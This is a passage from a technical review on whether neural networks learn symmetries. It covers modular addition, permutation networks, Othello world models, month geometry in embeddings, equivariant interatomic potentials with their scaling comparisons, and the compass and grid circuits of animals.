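The training history shows that accuracy on the training pairs didn't cause the symmetry, because the same network fitted those pairs about equally well with and without it. Nanda and colleagues tracked the trigonometric method by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies present, and memorisation by measuring the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. The network memorised the pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method gradually took over, while the overall training and test losses hardly changed.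 The memorised solution faded and the test accuracy rose only after that.

Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks never generalised on this task. Weight decay, which the main experiment used, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This favours the trigonometric method, which needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The result gives some support to the idea that pressure for simplicity leads to symmetry, although small weights aren't the same as a short program. The argument from tracking needed that idea but didn't include it.

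The network filled in the missing 70% of the addition table, whereas Perin and Deny's networks failed to fill in a single missing pose. One likely reason is that the addition network can place its symbols anywhere in its internal space, while images of digits have fixed similarities between their pixels. The gaps also differ, because with 30% of the pairs, each number still appears in training alongside about 34 others in each position. If the number 6 never appeared, training would provide no information about where to place it on the circle, and the network couldn't add it to anything. The addition network therefore can't serve as a model for an agent that has never left positions 0 to 4.

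Even perfect accuracy on every pair doesn't make the scores symmetric. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that different training settings can produce different mechanisms. In one of these, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle. The score for c is then approximately

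|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor still picks out the right answer, but the first depends on how far apart a and b are. On the ring of eight, 6 + 3 and 5 + 4 both give 1, but the first factor is 0.38 for 6 + 3 and 0.92 for 5 + 4. Such a network gives symmetric answers, as any accurate network must, but its confidence isn't symmetric.

### Two explanations of a network that multiplies permutations

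Permutations are a harder test than addition because the order in which they are applied matters. Swapping the first two cards in a hand of five and then reversing the hand gives a different result from reversing it first. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer to take two of these rearrangements, a and b, and output the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

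They concluded that the network stores a matrix for each rearrangement and multiplies the matrices. It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹, which is largest when c = ab. The trigonometric method is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a plane.

The network relied mostly on a set of 4 by 4 matrices for which the trace is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. The right answer matches on all five cards, so it scores 4. The best wrong answers match on only three and score 2, because two rearrangements that agree on four cards must also agree on the fifth.

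These traces, together with a simpler quantity that depends only on whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the 4 by 4 product matrices almost exactly from the hidden activity. When they removed the directions that encoded those matrices, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random.

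Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the odd-or-even quantity, they found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies matrices. In their account, each neuron tests one fact about the result, such as whether the first card ends up in fifth place. Mathematicians call the set of all rearrangements with that property a coset.

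Suppose the network applies b first and then a. The neuron adds two numbers, one that depends only on where b sends the first card and another that depends only on which place a moves to fifth. Each number takes one of five values, chosen so that the two cancel exactly when the places match. For example, if b sends the first card to third place and a moves third place to fifth, the total is zero and the neuron outputs zero. An ordinary neuron responds only to positive totals, so other neurons with the signs reversed detect negative ones. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of card and place, identify the whole rearrangement.

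Stander and colleagues measured this pattern by dividing the variance of each neuron's input within the cosets of a subgroup by its total variance. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup for the one that gave the lowest ratio. Across 228 networks trained on rearrangements of five or six items, this ratio was below 1 for over 99% of neurons and below one in a million for most.

Their interventions are harder to reconcile with the matrix multiplication account. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, because inputs that cancel still cancel when both signs change, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the neurons' response with the absolute value of the sum of their inputs, which lets each neuron detect every mismatch, reduced the loss without retraining. The scores alone can't show which account is right, because counting the cosets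 that contain both ab and c is another way of counting the cards that ab and c put in the same place, so both accounts predict similar scores.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts. They found that the matrices identified by Chughtai and colleagues permute a small set of vectors stored in the weights, which also produces the coset pattern. The resulting scores are approximately equivariant in each input separately, although nothing in the architecture requires it.

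Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Their program allowed for every difference between the real network and the idealised one. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained on five items, and ran about three times as fast as checking every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful bounds. The networks without a strong bound may still be symmetric, but the explanation is less complete for them.

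Which symmetric solution a network finds depends partly on chance. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets, across 50 runs with different random starting weights. Weight decay doesn't fully explain which sets a network learns, because the networks often learned one set of 4 by 4 matrices rather than another that would have performed better with weights of the same total size.

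### Mine and yours on an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move captures the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The rules treat the colours alike, so if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same.

Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activity. Probes with a hidden layer could recover the colour of the disc on each square, but linear probes did poorly.

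Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. A linear probe for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move was right for up to 99.6% of squares, while one for whether it was black or white never exceeded 75%. Working out a disc's colour from whose it is requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine those two facts in the necessary way.

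They also checked that the network uses this code by adding the direction for "mine" to its activity at a square that held an opponent's disc. If the network uses the code, its predictions should match the legal moves on a board with that disc flipped. Measured against those moves, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. This check is necessary because a network may not use information that a probe can read from it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe could read the board from a one-layer network, but the network didn't use that information to choose its moves.

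The "mine and yours" code is invariant to swapping the colours and the player to move, so it has one of the game's symmetries. Nobody built this symmetry in, and accuracy didn't require it, since a network could give the same legal moves from a black-and-white code and a record of whose turn it is. The symmetric code needs fewer rules because the same ones work for both players. A transformer also applies the same weights at every move, which makes a rule that works on every turn especially easy to learn.

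The evidence for symmetry here is indirect. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared two ways of reading the board, but they didn't measure how the network's output changes when the colours are swapped. That test would need positions that hardly ever occur in training. Black moves first, so unless a player has had to pass, the number of discs on the board determines whose turn it is. Swapping the colours in a typical position keeps the number of discs the same but makes it the other player's turn. The rules also stay the same when the board is rotated, but the "mine and yours" code isn't evidence that the network treats rotated positions alike, because a network that handles each corner differently could equally well use that code.

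The network may not rely only on its board code. Late in the game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features, so the original result is less likely to be a quirk of one network. This similarity doesn't show that all seven have the same symmetries.

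### Circles and lines from word statistics

Language models often represent the months of the year as points on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a symmetry in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them, so April and June appear together about as often as May and July.

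Their proof concerns word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that simple models assign to words based on which words appear together. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, these models learn a compressed version of a table whose entries are approximately

M_ij = log( P_ij / (P_i · P_j) )

An entry in the table is positive if the two words appear together more often than they would by chance. Compressing the table means finding lists of numbers whose dot products reproduce it as closely as possible.

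The four seasons show how a circle emerges. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. Each row averages 0.2, and subtracting that leaves 0.8, 0 and −0.8. These are the dot products of four points spaced evenly around a circle of radius about 0.89, with neighbouring seasons at right angles and opposite seasons on opposite sides of the centre.

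With 12 months, the embedding contains waves that go round once a year, twice a year and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that the table's entries fall roughly exponentially as the interval between months grows, which makes the slowest waves the largest. The two largest components form a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Years in history don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Slow waves along this curve can be combined into something close to a straight line, which explains why a linear probe can recover a year, or the latitude and longitude of a city.

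Karkada and colleagues found that these predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activity of large language models, but the proof covers only the embeddings. Large language models also use context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt made the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

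The circle survived even after all 144 entries relating one month to another were deleted from the table, because the table contains many other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite, and together these words determine where each month belongs. The pattern is spread over thousands of words, so the deletion has little effect on it. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

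In this case, the symmetry comes from the statistics of the training data. The theorem assumes that these statistics depend only on the interval, and the geometry follows from that assumption. If writers mentioned winter months together far more often than summer ones, the same training would produce a lopsided loop. Likewise, an agent that spends most of its time near one position on a ring could learn a distorted map, even though the ring is symmetric.

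A circular code also doesn't show that the model uses the circle to calculate. Feucht and colleagues conclude in *Arithmetic in the wild* (2026) that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Llama may therefore work out which month comes five months after November without rotating around the circle of months.

### Accurate orbits without a consistent law

Newton's law of gravitation is a compact, symmetric description of a planet's motion. It gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, so it is the same in every direction and in every solar system. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits accurately had learned anything like this law.

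Their method, the inductive bias probe, adapts a trained model to a new task using a small amount of data and examines how it extrapolates. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the force on a planet, because Newtonian mechanics derives the planet's motion from that force. The transformer predicted orbits well but showed little tendency to predict Newtonian forces. Vafa and colleagues fitted a formula to its force predictions and obtained a different law of gravitation for each sample of data.

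Models that scored better on such probes also did better when retrained for other tasks that depended on the same world model. Othello models showed a similar shortcut when probed, tending to extrapolate according to the set of legal next moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so a model that treats them alike has lost information about the state of the game.

This is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a single law that holds everywhere. It is weaker evidence about symmetry, because the probe doesn't compare the model's predictions for an orbit and a rotated copy of it. A model could use a wrong law that is still the same in every direction. It could also predict orbits without representing forces, by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions, as Kepler did before Newton.

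Liu and colleagues pursue this distinction in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). When they changed the transformer's inductive biases by having it predict positions as continuous quantities and training it on noisy histories, it learned to fit ellipses. It developed representations of Newtonian forces only when they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, which makes it hard to fit a whole ellipse. Two accurate predictors can therefore have different internal models, and which model a network learns depends on the input its designer gives it.

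### Video models at unfamiliar speeds

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video models on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell under gravity, then tested them on motions missing from the training data. The models were nearly perfect at speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, and neither larger models nor more data fixed this. The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects and motions, especially when the training data included more varied combinations.

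In one experiment on mirror symmetry, the model learned from videos of fast balls moving right and mirrored copies in which they moved left. Given the opening frames of a slow ball moving right, it sometimes generated a continuation in which the ball reversed direction. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. A slow ball's position changes little from frame to frame, so a video of a ball moving the other way can be the closest training example.

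The training data covered both directions completely, so the model might have treated left and right alike while making this mistake in both. Full coverage of that symmetry did not give the model a different one, symmetry under a shared change of velocity, which Lillemark and colleagues built into their model's memory.

These models were small by current standards and were trained only on simulated balls, so their failures may not carry over to the latest video generators. Recent physics tests for newer systems include *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) and *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which probes the dynamics of video world models through their response to forcing. A physics test measures symmetry only if it compares a scene with its transformed copy, and to measure generalisation, one of the two must also have been missing from training. That is hard to establish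 for a commercial model whose training data are secret.

### Measuring equivariance error in a trained network

A more direct method works on any network whose inputs can change smoothly. Gruver and colleagues describe it in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022). They rotate or shift an input by a small amount t, run the network f, undo the transformation on the output, and see how fast the result changes:

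Lf(x) = rate of change of g_t⁻¹·f(g_t·x) at t = 0

If the network is equivariant, undoing the transformation always gives back the original output, so the rate is zero. The local equivariance error is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over the data.

For example, suppose f doubles the first coordinate of a point in the plane and leaves the second alone. Rotating (1, 0) by a small angle t gives approximately (1, t). Applying f gives (2, t), and rotating back gives approximately (2, −t). Without the rotations, f gives (2, 0), so the result changes at a rate of (0, −1) and the equivariance error isn't zero. If f doubled both coordinates, it would turn (1, t) into (2, 2t), and rotating back would give (2, 0).

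The chain rule also lets us divide the error among a network's layers. For two layers in sequence, the total error is the second layer's own error plus the first layer's error multiplied by the second layer's derivative. A designer can therefore find which layers lose the symmetry.

The method doesn't apply to the ring or to reflections, because they have no arbitrarily small transformations. For these, researchers have to compare outputs before and after a whole transformation. The method also measures only local error, which Gruver and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a proxy for strict equivariance. Small errors can accumulate over a large rotation, and an average over the training data can miss a large error elsewhere. If Wang's ordinary network had a low local error throughout its 90-degree training range, we would still know little about its predictions in the other 270 degrees.

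Gruver and colleagues applied the method to hundreds of trained image classifiers. Larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Some vision transformers, whose architecture doesn't enforce shift symmetry, were more equivariant after training than convolutional networks. Ordinary components of the convolutional networks, such as activation functions, broke some of their symmetry by creating detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent.

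Accuracy has to lead to some symmetry, by the 2ε bound, but the training data could also help explain this result. Photographs already show objects in many positions, and image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped copies as well. High orbit coverage could make a network both more accurate and more symmetric, and a comparison of finished networks can't separate this effect from the effect of accuracy on symmetry.

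To separate them, an experiment must change the coverage or the regularisation while keeping accuracy on the training data the same. The modular addition experiments come closest to this, because the network had already fitted its training pairs before weight decay made it symmetric.

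## Large-scale comparisons in molecular and physical modelling

Most of the experiments so far used small networks and little data, so built-in symmetry may have helped only because the ordinary networks had too few examples to learn it. Molecular modelling is a good place to check this. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy exactly unchanged and rotates the force on every atom in the same way. Researchers can calculate both from quantum mechanics, and the largest training sets now hold more than 100 million atomic structures.

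A network that predicts energy and forces from the positions of atoms is called an interatomic potential. To simulate a molecule, a program uses the predicted forces to calculate where the atoms will be about half a femtosecond later, computes the forces at the new positions, and repeats. The potential and this update rule together predict how the molecule will change, so they form a world model without actions.

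Nearly all modern potentials have built-in symmetry under shifting the whole structure and under swapping atoms of the same element. Researchers disagree mainly about whether to build in rotational symmetry too. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) explain why rotations are different by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to see. Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms gives 30! copies, or about 10³², which is far too many to show a network. For rotations, they take an atom 4 ångströms from the centre and divide the sphere it can reach into patches 0.1 ångströms wide, which gives about 20,000 copies. This is an underestimate, because turning the structure about the line to that atom multiplies the number by roughly 250. But large datasets contain similar arrangements of atoms in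 many orientations, so the network doesn't need to see every rotated copy of each structure.

### A constant advantage on colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts, using simulations of rigid objects that fall and collide. Each scene has 3 to 10 objects, described by an average of 5,470 triangular faces. Both networks receive the scene at two moments and predict the position of every triangle corner at a third. Gravity doesn't break the symmetry because its direction is an input that rotates with the scene.

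They trained models of many sizes with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations each, and fitted the test error with

error = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. The total compute C is about 6ND for the standard transformer and 61ND for the equivariant one, which uses each parameter in more operations. Choosing the best N and D for each budget gives

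standard: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

Under the fitted laws, the best model size at 10¹⁸ operations is roughly 950,000 parameters for the standard transformer and 90,000 for the equivariant one. The equivariant model's error was about half as large throughout the tested range. The standard transformer would need about 13 times the compute to reach the same error.

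Taken literally, the two exponents imply that the standard transformer would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations, more than the largest language models of 2024 used. But the exponents' confidence intervals overlap, so the data are also consistent with a gap that never closes. A bigger caveat is that Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently, so much of its 13-fold advantage could disappear when measured in training time.

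They also fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples. With few examples, the standard transformer fell much further behind the equivariant one, but data augmentation made it equally data-efficient when training repeated the examples thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the twofold gap remained.

### A growing advantage on molecules

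Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a gap that widens with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures, showing each structure once. In all four, neighbouring atoms exchange messages, and the error falls as a power of compute:

- An unconstrained network, which works directly with the arrows between atoms, had an exponent of 0.142.
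- EGNN, which carries vectors that rotate with the molecule, had an exponent of 0.173.
- GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, had an exponent of 0.255.
- eSEN, which carries higher-order tensors that can describe finer variation with direction, had an exponent of 0.403.

The table compares the unconstrained network with eSEN, based on the fitted curves. The last column gives the corresponding ratio for the two transformers that Brehmer and colleagues tested.

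| Compute (operations) | Unconstrained error | eSEN error | Ratio | Ratio for colliding objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.67 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.48 | 0.11 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.35 | 0.043 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Because the scaling exponents differ, no fixed multiple of compute lets the unconstrained network match eSEN at every scale. The unconstrained network needs about 490 times as much compute to match the error eSEN reaches with 10¹⁶ operations, and about 33,000 times as much to match the error eSEN reaches with 10¹⁷, if the curve extends that far. The architectures ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours on identical graphics processors (GPUs) instead of operations.

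Symmetry alone can't explain most of this. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, and eSEN's exponent improved when its tensors went from order 2 to order 4. Going from no rotation symmetry to EGNN raised the exponent by only 0.03. A symmetric network's expressive power seems to matter more than symmetry itself. The unconstrained network was also a basic design that got worse with extra layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers, which were unstable when scaled up for this task.

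Existing theory doesn't predict the effect either. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result, a continuous symmetry improves the exponent relating error to sample size by reducing the dimension of the problem. Rotations remove only three of the roughly 3n dimensions of a molecule with n atoms.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh then tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding a penalty computed on five rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent stayed the same, but each training step took six times as much compute, so the error at a given compute budget was nearly 30% higher. In another test, they trained on 1% of the data, repeated 100 times. Augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the original exponent of about 0.14, but didn't improve on it. They tested only one simple penalty. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes another kind, which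 acts on a transformer's internal representations instead of its predictions.

### One architecture with the symmetry switched on and off

Comparing different architectures can't isolate the effect of symmetry, so *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) uses several versions of one convolutional design. The table compares a version that respects rotations and shifts with one that respects only shifts.

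| Test | Rotations and shifts | Shifts only |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules: error in dipole moment | 10.4 | 22.1 |
| Molecules: share of generated molecules that are stable | 93.1% | 81.6% |
| Objects: overlap with true parts, usual orientation | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Objects: overlap with true parts, rotated | 84.2% | 31.6% |
| Human motion: prediction error, usual orientation | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Human motion: prediction error, rotated | 5.4 | 52.7 |

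On objects and human motion, the two versions perform almost equally well in the usual orientation. The shifts-only version fails only when the test data are rotated, so a benchmark without rotated data would not detect the failure.

The rotation-equivariant version took about ten times as long per pass through the data, so Vadgama and colleagues enlarged the shifts-only version until it used as much compute. This raised its score on rotated inputs in the object task by about one percentage point. They acknowledge that their computing resources were modest and that they didn't test transformers.

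One of the other versions used only distances between points, which made it exactly symmetric but too restricted. It scored 79.1% on objects in every orientation, and it couldn't predict motion at all because distances don't specify direction. Another version had the full rotation-equivariant layers but also received each point's coordinates as plain numbers. Its score on rotated objects fell to 36.7%, so one input that doesn't transform correctly is enough to undo the benefit of symmetric layers.

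### What the leading models use

The best-known model to drop built-in rotation symmetry is AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Its predecessor had an equivariant structure module, but AlphaFold 3 relies on data augmentation instead. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures. AlphaFold 3's success shows that a leading model can do without the constraint, but not how an equivariant version with the same data and compute would have performed.

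Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard, ranks interatomic potentials by how well they identify stable crystals, find their exact structures and predict how they conduct heat. In February 2026, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* announced that PET-OAM-XL, a model without built-in rotation symmetry, had reached first place. The company Mirror then claimed the top position for an equivariant model, EquiformerV3. According to Mirror's *A new AI architecture advancing the frontier of chemical simulation*, EquiformerV3 needed 3.6 times less training compute than PET-OAM-XL.

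Entries from October 2026 have since overtaken both. DPA-4.1 leads with a combined score of 0.913 out of 1, and PET-OAM-XL is eighth with 0.898. *DPA4* (2026) describes the DPA4 family as built from equivariant layers. PET-OAM-XL has 730 million parameters, while DPA-4.1-Air, a smaller member of the leading family trained on the same data, scores almost as high (0.893) with 5 million.

Comparing parameter counts can be misleading, though, because an unconstrained network can need less compute per parameter. Bigi and colleagues trained a 190-million-parameter version of PET on small molecules and compared it with eSEN. PET had lower energy errors on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. It trained for three times as many passes through the data, but they estimate that the total compute was about the same. These results are hard to reconcile with a general law that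 unconstrained networks scale badly. PET is a carefully designed transformer, so the low exponent that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured may partly reflect their choice of unconstrained network.

### How asymmetric the unconstrained models are

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how well PET had learned rotational symmetry from augmented data. They rotated each structure many ways, rotated the predictions back, and took the standard deviation of the results as the equivariance error. In the median case, this was 10% of the model's total error for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. Elesedy and Zaidi proved that the asymmetric part of a model's predictions adds to the squared error, so removing it would typically reduce the squared error by only about 1% for energy and 10% for forces.

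PET also took time to learn the symmetry. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its force predictions hardly changed when the molecule rotated. Then, quite suddenly, they began to rotate with it, as forces should. The equivariance error for one part of the stress rose during training because the early predictions were close to zero, and a prediction of zero is trivially symmetric, like a model of the ring that never moves.

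A stricter test measures how far a model deviates from exact symmetry, rather than how that deviation compares with the model's other errors. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, graded 64 potentials against properties that the true energy has exactly. In their rotation test, models with built-in equivariance deviate only by rounding error, while models that learn the symmetry from augmented data deviate by more. The score is exp(−d/λ), where d is the deviation and λ a fixed tolerance, so a deviation of five times the tolerance scores 0.007. A score near zero would therefore mean that a model clearly isn't symmetric, but not that its asymmetry is large compared with its other errors.

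### Do small asymmetries spoil long simulations?

Small errors could matter if they build up over millions of steps. Noether's theorem applies properly here, unlike in the argument about tracking, because the forces derive from a single energy function. An isolated molecule keeps its angular momentum if that energy is the same in every orientation, but a predicted energy that varies slightly with orientation produces a twisting force that shouldn't exist.

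Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, looked for this effect with an early version of PET trained on 1,593 configurations of bulk water. They first simulated a single water molecule in empty space, a system very unlike the training data. Its energy stayed constant for several nanoseconds, but its angular momentum slowly changed direction. Averaging the predictions over 36 rotated and reflected copies greatly slowed this drift.

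Langer and colleagues then simulated 512 water molecules at room temperature for one nanosecond, or about two million steps. The molecules showed no preference for any direction. The structure of the liquid and the speed at which molecules moved and turned were the same with and without averaging, within statistical error. This is good evidence that the asymmetry is harmless in conditions like those in the training data. They caution that no amount of testing can rule out special cases in which the asymmetry does harm.

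Bigi and colleagues found such a case in titanium. One of its crystal forms, body-centred cubic, is unstable at low temperature. In an equivariant model, the forces that would break the crystal's symmetry are exactly zero, so a search for the nearest stable structure never leaves the cubic form. PET's small asymmetries pushed the crystal out of this form, and it relaxed into a quite different structure. Averaging over rotations delayed this but didn't prevent it. Studying the cubic form with PET therefore requires imposing its symmetry separately, though the asymmetries might help in a search for a stable structure.

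A simulation conserves energy when its forces are the slopes of a single energy function, whether or not that function is symmetric. Some models skip calculating slopes and predict forces directly, which makes them two to three times faster but removes the guarantee that energy won't drift. *How simple can you go?* (Eissler, Korjakow and Ganscha, 2025) describes a plain transformer that has no built-in symmetry and predicts forces directly. Its energy stayed nearly constant for a range of small structures but diverged for larger ones.

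The leaderboard suggests that calculating forces from an energy can matter more than rotation symmetry. On its heat-conduction measure, the equivariant model eqV2 M, which predicts forces directly, has an error of 1.77, while PET-OAM-XL, which calculates them from an energy, has an error of 0.12. These two models differ in other ways, but the ORB models, which have no built-in rotation symmetry, show the same pattern. The ORB versions that predict forces directly have errors of about 1.7, and their successor, which calculates forces from an energy, has an error of 0.21.

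### What built-in symmetry costs

When examples are scarce, built-in symmetry is the safer option because it covers every orientation without extra training. Augmentation can do nearly as well if the model can train on the data many times over. When training compute is the limit, equivariant models have done better in published comparisons, but the size of their advantage depends on the task, the unconstrained model they are compared with, and whether researchers measure compute in operations or hours.

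A network is trained once but may run billions of times in simulations, so its speed in use can be especially important. Current GPUs are best at large, uniform matrix multiplications, which make up most of an ordinary transformer's computation, while equivariant layers often need many smaller, specialised operations. Bigi and colleagues found that their unconstrained models offered an excellent compromise between speed and accuracy, though they expect further engineering to shift the balance towards either unconstrained or equivariant models.

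*Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) introduces an equivariant potential designed together with its low-level GPU code. The largest version approaches the accuracy of MACE, a widely used family of equivariant models, at about 100 times the measured speed. This suggests that equivariant networks are slow partly because of their software, not only because of their symmetry.

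Ease of optimisation is harder to measure. Unconstrained networks need more passes through the data because they have to learn the symmetry as well as the physics. But they can use training methods that engineers have refined for years on language models. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that better-tuned starting weights may explain part of the difference in how their two transformers scaled.

### From molecules to agents

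A simulation feeds a potential's predictions back into it, much as the ring agent updates its position without new observations. The water simulations are relevant to agents because they show that a learned, slightly imperfect symmetry can hold over millions of such steps. But a thermostat steadied the simulation, and the results were averaged over hundreds of molecules pointing in all directions, whereas an agent follows one path and chooses actions by comparing predictions. A small asymmetry can change its choice when two options are close, and a planner that searches widely will tend to find actions whose results its model overestimates.

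The training data differ even more. Chemists know that rotation is an exact symmetry, so they can rotate every structure at random and show an unconstrained network the complete orbit. An agent that has seen only part of the ring can't do this unless it already knows the symmetry. The success of PET and AlphaFold 3 is thus evidence about learning a known symmetry from full coverage. Vadgama and colleagues' tests on rotated objects and movements are closer to the agent's situation. In those tests, the networks without rotation symmetry failed, even after their designers increased their compute tenfold.

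The balanced titanium crystal is like the ring agent when food is equally far away in both directions. A deterministic policy that respects the reflection can't choose a step in either direction, so the agent needs something that breaks the symmetry, such as a random choice, to move.

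## Evidence from animals and people

Some of the circuits that animals use to track heading and position are visibly symmetric, although no one designed them to be. They show that a biological world model can have a symmetry of space. It is much harder to tell whether tracking produced that symmetry, because most recordings come from adult animals, whose circuits have already formed.

### A compass made of neurons

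A fruit fly tracks its heading, the direction it is facing, with neurons whose branches form a ring in the middle of its brain. According to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, neighbouring neurons in this ring respond to neighbouring headings. At any moment, one patch of the ring, called a bump, is active. The bump moves round the ring as the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stops. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* reports that the bump follows the fly's turns even in darkness, so the fly must be updating its heading from its own movements.

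*Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) describes two circuits that could do this. One holds the bump in place by combining excitation between nearby neurons with inhibition across the whole ring. The other moves the bump clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on the turn, by passing activity to neighbouring neurons.

A toy version with eight groups of neurons in a ring, numbered 0 to 7, shows how the first circuit works. Each group excites itself with strength 2/3 and its two neighbours with strength 1/3, and inhibits the other five with strength 1/3. Suppose group 2 has activity 1, groups 1 and 3 have activity 1/2, and the rest are silent. Group 2 then receives 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1, and groups 1 and 3 each receive 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. Every other group receives a negative total and stays silent, so the bump of activity stays exactly the same.

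The connection strengths depend only on the distance between groups, so the bump is equally stable anywhere on the ring. If one group excited itself more strongly than the others, the bump could drift towards certain headings whenever the fly was in the dark. Accurate tracking in this kind of circuit therefore depends on connections that are at least approximately symmetric. Other kinds of circuit could track heading without such connections, as the nine-state tracker of the ring does.

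Theorists proposed such circuits in the 1990s, long before anyone could observe one directly. In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) describe the work on flies by Kim and colleagues (2017) as the most beautiful experimental confirmation. Mammals also have heading cells. These are spread over several brain regions rather than arranged in a physical ring, but their joint activity traces out a ring.

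### Why a repeating code suits shifts

Position is harder to represent than heading because it doesn't wrap around. Mammals seem to solve this partly with grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places, arranged in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. An animal's grid cells are grouped into only a handful of modules. Cells in the same module have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts but not rotated.

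Dorrell and Whittington explain the advantage by comparing three codes. A code with one cell for each place is easy to update, because the active cell and the direction of the step determine the next cell, but it needs as many cells as places. If each cell fires at several arbitrary places, combinations of cells can represent many more places, but the animal has to learn separately what follows each combination. Grid cells also use combinations, but each module can update on its own by the same rule everywhere.

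In a corridor, for example, one module might have three cells and repeat every three steps, while another has five cells and repeats every five. At position 7, cell 1 is active in the first module and cell 2 in the second, because these are the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 5. A step to the right activates the next cell in each module, giving cells 2 and 3, which is the code for position 8. Together, the eight cells can distinguish 15 positions. Three modules with periods of 7, 8 and 9 could distinguish 504 positions with 24 cells.

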